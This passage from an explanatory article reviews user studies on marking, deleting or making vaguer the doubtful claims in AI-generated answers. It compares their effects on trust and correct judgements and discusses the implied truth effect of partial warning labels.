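| Delete doubtful text | He studied architecture [..] |
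| Make doubtful text vaguer | He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s |

Marking the doubtful parts of an answer gives the reader the same information as marking the reliable parts. Deleting the doubtful parts or making them vaguer hides what the model originally wrote.

### Colouring every phrase

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of colouring an answer in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. The first used the half-wrong answer about Beyoncé's films. For the second, the researchers planted errors in a language model's correct answers to a medical question and a human-resources question, and showed each person one of the two answers.

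Everyone first saw the plain answer with its source, then six versions with marks. Some versions coloured all of the text on a scale from red to green, some coloured only low-scoring text, and some added the score as a number. Each style had one version that scored whole phrases and one that scored single terms (mostly words). People rated each version from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease of checking, first experiment | Ease of checking, second experiment |
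|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Only doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Every term coloured | 3.62 | 3.34 | 4.72 | 4.23 |
| Only doubtful terms coloured | 3.49 | 3.18 | 4.88 | 4.44 |

People preferred the version with every phrase coloured. When they ranked all seven versions in the second experiment, its average rank was 2.6, a full place ahead of the next version, and plain text averaged 5.1. They also trusted this version more than plain text in both experiments.

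The evidence that it makes checking easier is weaker. Ratings rose clearly in the first experiment, but the rise in the second was half as large and could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Colouring every term made checking seem harder in the second experiment, and adding numbers to the terms lowered the rating to 3.57. Do and colleagues suggest there were too many marks. The human-resources and medical answers had 39 and 17 marked terms, compared with 10 in the Beyoncé answer, and a smaller share of their marked terms were wrong.

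None of these outcomes measured whether people judged the answer correctly, and people rated its accuracy only once, before seeing any marks. The scores behind the colours were also better than a product could offer, because the researchers assigned them by hand in the first experiment and used software to compare each altered phrase with the correct original in the second.

Do and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the colours helped people trust the system the right amount. In the first experiment, once people saw the marks, trust fell among the 17 who had rated the plain answer as fairly accurate and rose among the other 87, who had rated it lower. The second experiment showed the same pattern.

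This shift is the hoped-for result, but it could also have occurred without the colours. Part of any rating is chance, so people chosen for a high or low first rating tend to give one closer to the average the next time. No group rated the plain version twice, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the colours.

Experiments that did record people's decisions give little reason to prefer a full highlighting scale. Adding green highlights to red ones made no clear difference to car shoppers' decisions in a study by Spatharioti and colleagues. Shading every word of a medical answer led people to accept more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones.

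### Deleting doubtful text or making it vaguer

Do and Geyer, also at IBM, tested the other options on 148 of the company's employees. They used eight biographies of little-known people written by ChatGPT. Human annotators had already labelled every fact in them as right or wrong for an earlier dataset. The biographies contained 34 facts on average, and 43% of the facts were wrong.

Each participant saw four biographies, all in the same one of five versions: plain, with doubtful text in orange, with reliable text in blue, with doubtful text deleted, or with doubtful text made vaguer. Participants had to imagine being journalists whose reputation depended on the result. After each biography, they judged whether one statement about its subject was correct. They could open the subject's Wikipedia page, which the researchers told them to treat as accurate.

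| Version | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia | Trust (1 to 5) | Rated correctness of the answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 78% | 58% | 3.22 | 3.15 |
| Doubtful text marked | 66% | 37% | 3.23 | 2.78 |
| Reliable text marked | 78% | 60% | 3.31 | 3.17 |
| Doubtful text deleted | 86% | 59% | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Doubtful text made vaguer | 90% | 56% | 3.87 | 3.78 |

People who saw doubtful text marked made significantly fewer correct judgements than people who saw it deleted or made vaguer. No other difference in correct judgements was significant, including those between plain text and each of the other versions. Do and Geyer conclude that hiding doubtful text calibrated trust better than plain text did. People gave higher trust ratings when doubtful text was hidden than when they saw plain text, but the data don't establish that they judged the answers better.

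The low score for marked text is still surprising. The orange marks came from human labels, so someone who called every marked fact wrong and every unmarked fact right would have made almost no mistakes. People who saw the reliable text marked could have used the opposite rule, but they did no better than people with plain text.

One possible reason is that people who saw orange marks checked less. They opened Wikipedia for 37% of the biographies, compared with 58% for plain text, though this difference wasn't significant either. Even if it is real, it could explain the whole gap in correct judgements only if people who opened the page were always right and the others did no better than guessing. Some people may also have read the orange as emphasis, since people normally use highlighter pens to mark what is important. The researchers had switched from yellow to orange after a small pilot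 study because participants associated orange with something being wrong, but the change may not have been enough to prevent that misreading.

### The case for hiding

Do and Geyer argue that an accurate answer serves people better than a transparent one. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that speakers shouldn't say what they believe to be false. A system breaks that rule when it detects that a sentence may be wrong but still shows it, highlighted in orange. Some programmers in a study by Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues similarly wondered why the AI was showing them its own mistakes.

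The experiment supports this argument less than the table suggests, because the researchers took the statements from the facts in the original biography. The version with deletions no longer contained the false facts, so a person could call a statement correct if it appeared in the text and incorrect if it didn't, and be right almost every time. With plain text, the same method would have led them to accept every false statement.

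Deletion thus made the task less a test of judgement and more a search for matching words. In one sense this is a benefit, since readers can safely believe a text without errors. But because deletion removed every error, the experiment can't show how people cope with errors that deletion misses.

In the human check by Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, deleting every claim with an uncertainty score of 0.5 or more would have removed 226 false claims and 65 true ones, and left 147 false claims in the text.

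Whether deletion is worthwhile depends on how many of the claims lack support. Given 100 claims, 43 of them unsupported, the support detector HallOumi would delete about 39 of the unsupported claims and 14 of the supported ones, at the error rates that Agnoli and colleagues measured. In Google's AI Overviews, where far fewer claims lack support, about two thirds of the claims it deleted would be supported. If losing a supported claim is as bad as keeping an unsupported one, deletion with this detector does more good than harm only when more than about a fifth of the claims lack support. Some of the unsupported claims it deleted would also be true, like the one about Harrison's film soundtrack.

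Deletion also takes the decision away from readers. The effect is the same as if they rejected every marked claim without checking it. When claims are marked instead, readers who check them can keep the true ones and correct details such as a wrong date. In the sentence about the architecture student, "[..]" replaces the deleted text, so readers have nothing to check.

This loss matters only for people who would have checked. Most don't, judging by how rarely people open the sources in AI Overviews. Readers who never check can only believe or disbelieve a marked claim, and a precise detector might well be right more often than they would. That is probably the strongest argument for hiding, but it requires a much more precise detector than the argument for marking does, because readers can ignore a bad mark but can't restore a deleted sentence.

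Removing errors also keeps readers from seeing how often the model makes them. In the experiment, the model got 43% of the facts wrong, yet the people who saw the edited biographies trusted it most. When Do and Geyer asked people whether they had a good understanding of when the model might be wrong, the average rating was 3.69 out of 5 with doubtful text marked, 3.26 with plain text, 3.12 with deletions and 2.97 with vague wording. These differences could be due to chance, but they are in the expected direction. The extra trust was reasonable for the edited biographies, which were accurate. It would be less reasonable if the same person later used the model without the filter, or on a topic where the filter worked badly.

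Do and Geyer found little sign that readers disliked answers full of gaps, though they had expected it. Ratings for relevance, conciseness, completeness and coherence didn't differ significantly between the versions. The version with deletions had the lowest completeness rating, at 3.07 compared with 3.45 for plain text.

Do and Geyer concede that this may be because participants knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies (their average familiarity was 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 5), so they could see that something was missing but not whether it was important. Someone who asks about a medicine and gets an answer without the dose would notice. Do and Geyer say that their findings don't apply to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight, or to flawed or biased systems. They also suggest, but didn't test, a compromise in which the software hides doubtful text until the reader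 moves the mouse over the answer.

### Vague wording

Making a claim vaguer loses less information than deleting it. For example, "he moved to Paris in 1950" could become "he moved to another country in the 1950s." If the original claim is correct, the reader still learns part of it. If he actually moved to Brussels in 1953, the vaguer version is still true.

To produce this wording, Do and Geyer started from biographies that a language model had already split into single facts. A second model rewrote each wrong fact in vaguer terms, then merged all the facts back into one sentence. The researchers checked and corrected the results by hand so that rewriting mistakes wouldn't affect the experiment, but a product would have to work without these manual corrections.

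Choosing how vague to be is difficult. If the man never left his home country, "another country" is as false as "Paris", and only a much vaguer phrase would be safe. But a detector that flags a fact as doubtful usually can't measure how wrong it is. Do and Geyer mention earlier work by Mohri and Hashimoto, who make an answer less specific step by step until it is very likely to be correct. Taken too far, this method produces sentences that are true but useless. A parent asking for a painkiller dose needs a number, and Do and Geyer accept that health decisions may leave little or no room for vagueness.

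Vague wording may also change how people check. Before building their tool for ranking doubtful passages, Mei and colleagues watched 12 people read AI-written texts and mark whatever seemed uncertain. Exact dates, names and numbers often made these readers suspicious, and they usually wanted to look such details up on the web because that was quick. Vague passages also raised doubts, but readers were more likely to ask the model to explain those.

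A program that changes "1950" to "the 1950s" therefore removes a detail that might have led the reader to an outside source, and the reader may instead go back to the system that made the mistake. In Do and Geyer's experiment, people shown vague wording opened Wikipedia about as often as people shown plain text. But the experiment asked them to judge a specific statement, which gave them something to look up. People who read a vague sentence in ordinary use aren't given a statement to judge.

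### When unmarked text looks verified

Marking some sentences can change how people read the others. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues warn that readers of a partly highlighted answer may reasonably conclude that the software has checked the unmarked text and found it sound. Their detector, SpanUQ, doesn't verify anything, and it tends to leave the model's most confident errors unmarked.

Research on news headlines suggests the worry is justified. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false, and asked how accurate each one was. One group saw no warnings. The other group saw half of the false headlines with the label Facebook was using at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average accuracy rating of the headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187. But average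 ratings of headlines without the label rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones.

These effects are tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the label. In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues stamped the word "FALSE" in red across the picture. They showed 32 headlines, again half of them false, to 1,568 social media users willing to share political content, and asked which they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps, a second saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones.

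| Headlines that people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | n/a | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | n/a | n/a | 46.0% |

When the only stamp was "FALSE", people became more willing to share false headlines without a stamp. The researchers had told them that an unstamped headline was either true or unchecked, but 38% said afterwards that they thought the unstamped headlines had passed a check. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) likewise notes that explaining the labelling policy doesn't remove the effect.

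People had some reason to trust the unstamped headlines more. With "FALSE" stamps only, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that a rational reader would make the same inference, because a missing warning is weak evidence that a headline has passed a check. Readers likewise have some reason to trust text that a good detector leaves unmarked, since it contains fewer errors. The inference does harm when it makes people believe the remaining errors, or when they overestimate how much the detector catches.

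The stamps still helped overall, as the proportion of all 16 false headlines, stamped or not, that people would consider sharing fell from 29.8% to about 21%. With effects of the same size, this proportion would have risen only if fewer than about a third of the false headlines had carried a stamp. Many detectors catch more than a third of errors, but one set to a high threshold to avoid false alarms could catch fewer.

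No published experiment seems to test the implied truth effect on AI answers, and the effect may not carry over. Headlines come from many publishers, but the sentences of an answer all come from one system, so a mark on one sentence could also make readers doubt the sentences around it. To find out, researchers would have to leave some errors unmarked and compare how often people accept them when other parts of the answer are marked and when nothing is. Do and Geyer's experiment couldn't make this comparison because its human labels marked every known error.

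Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the effect for headlines and even reversed it slightly, since people could now tell that an unstamped headline was unchecked. But people also became less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp. The closest equivalent for AI answers is colouring reliable text green, but unlike the "TRUE" stamps, green marks would sometimes be wrong. In the human check by Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, about a quarter of the false claims had uncertainty scores below 0.2. A scale that showed such scores in green would mark those errors as reliable. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues advise designers to avoid any visual style that implies verification, and to tell readers that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a claim is correct.
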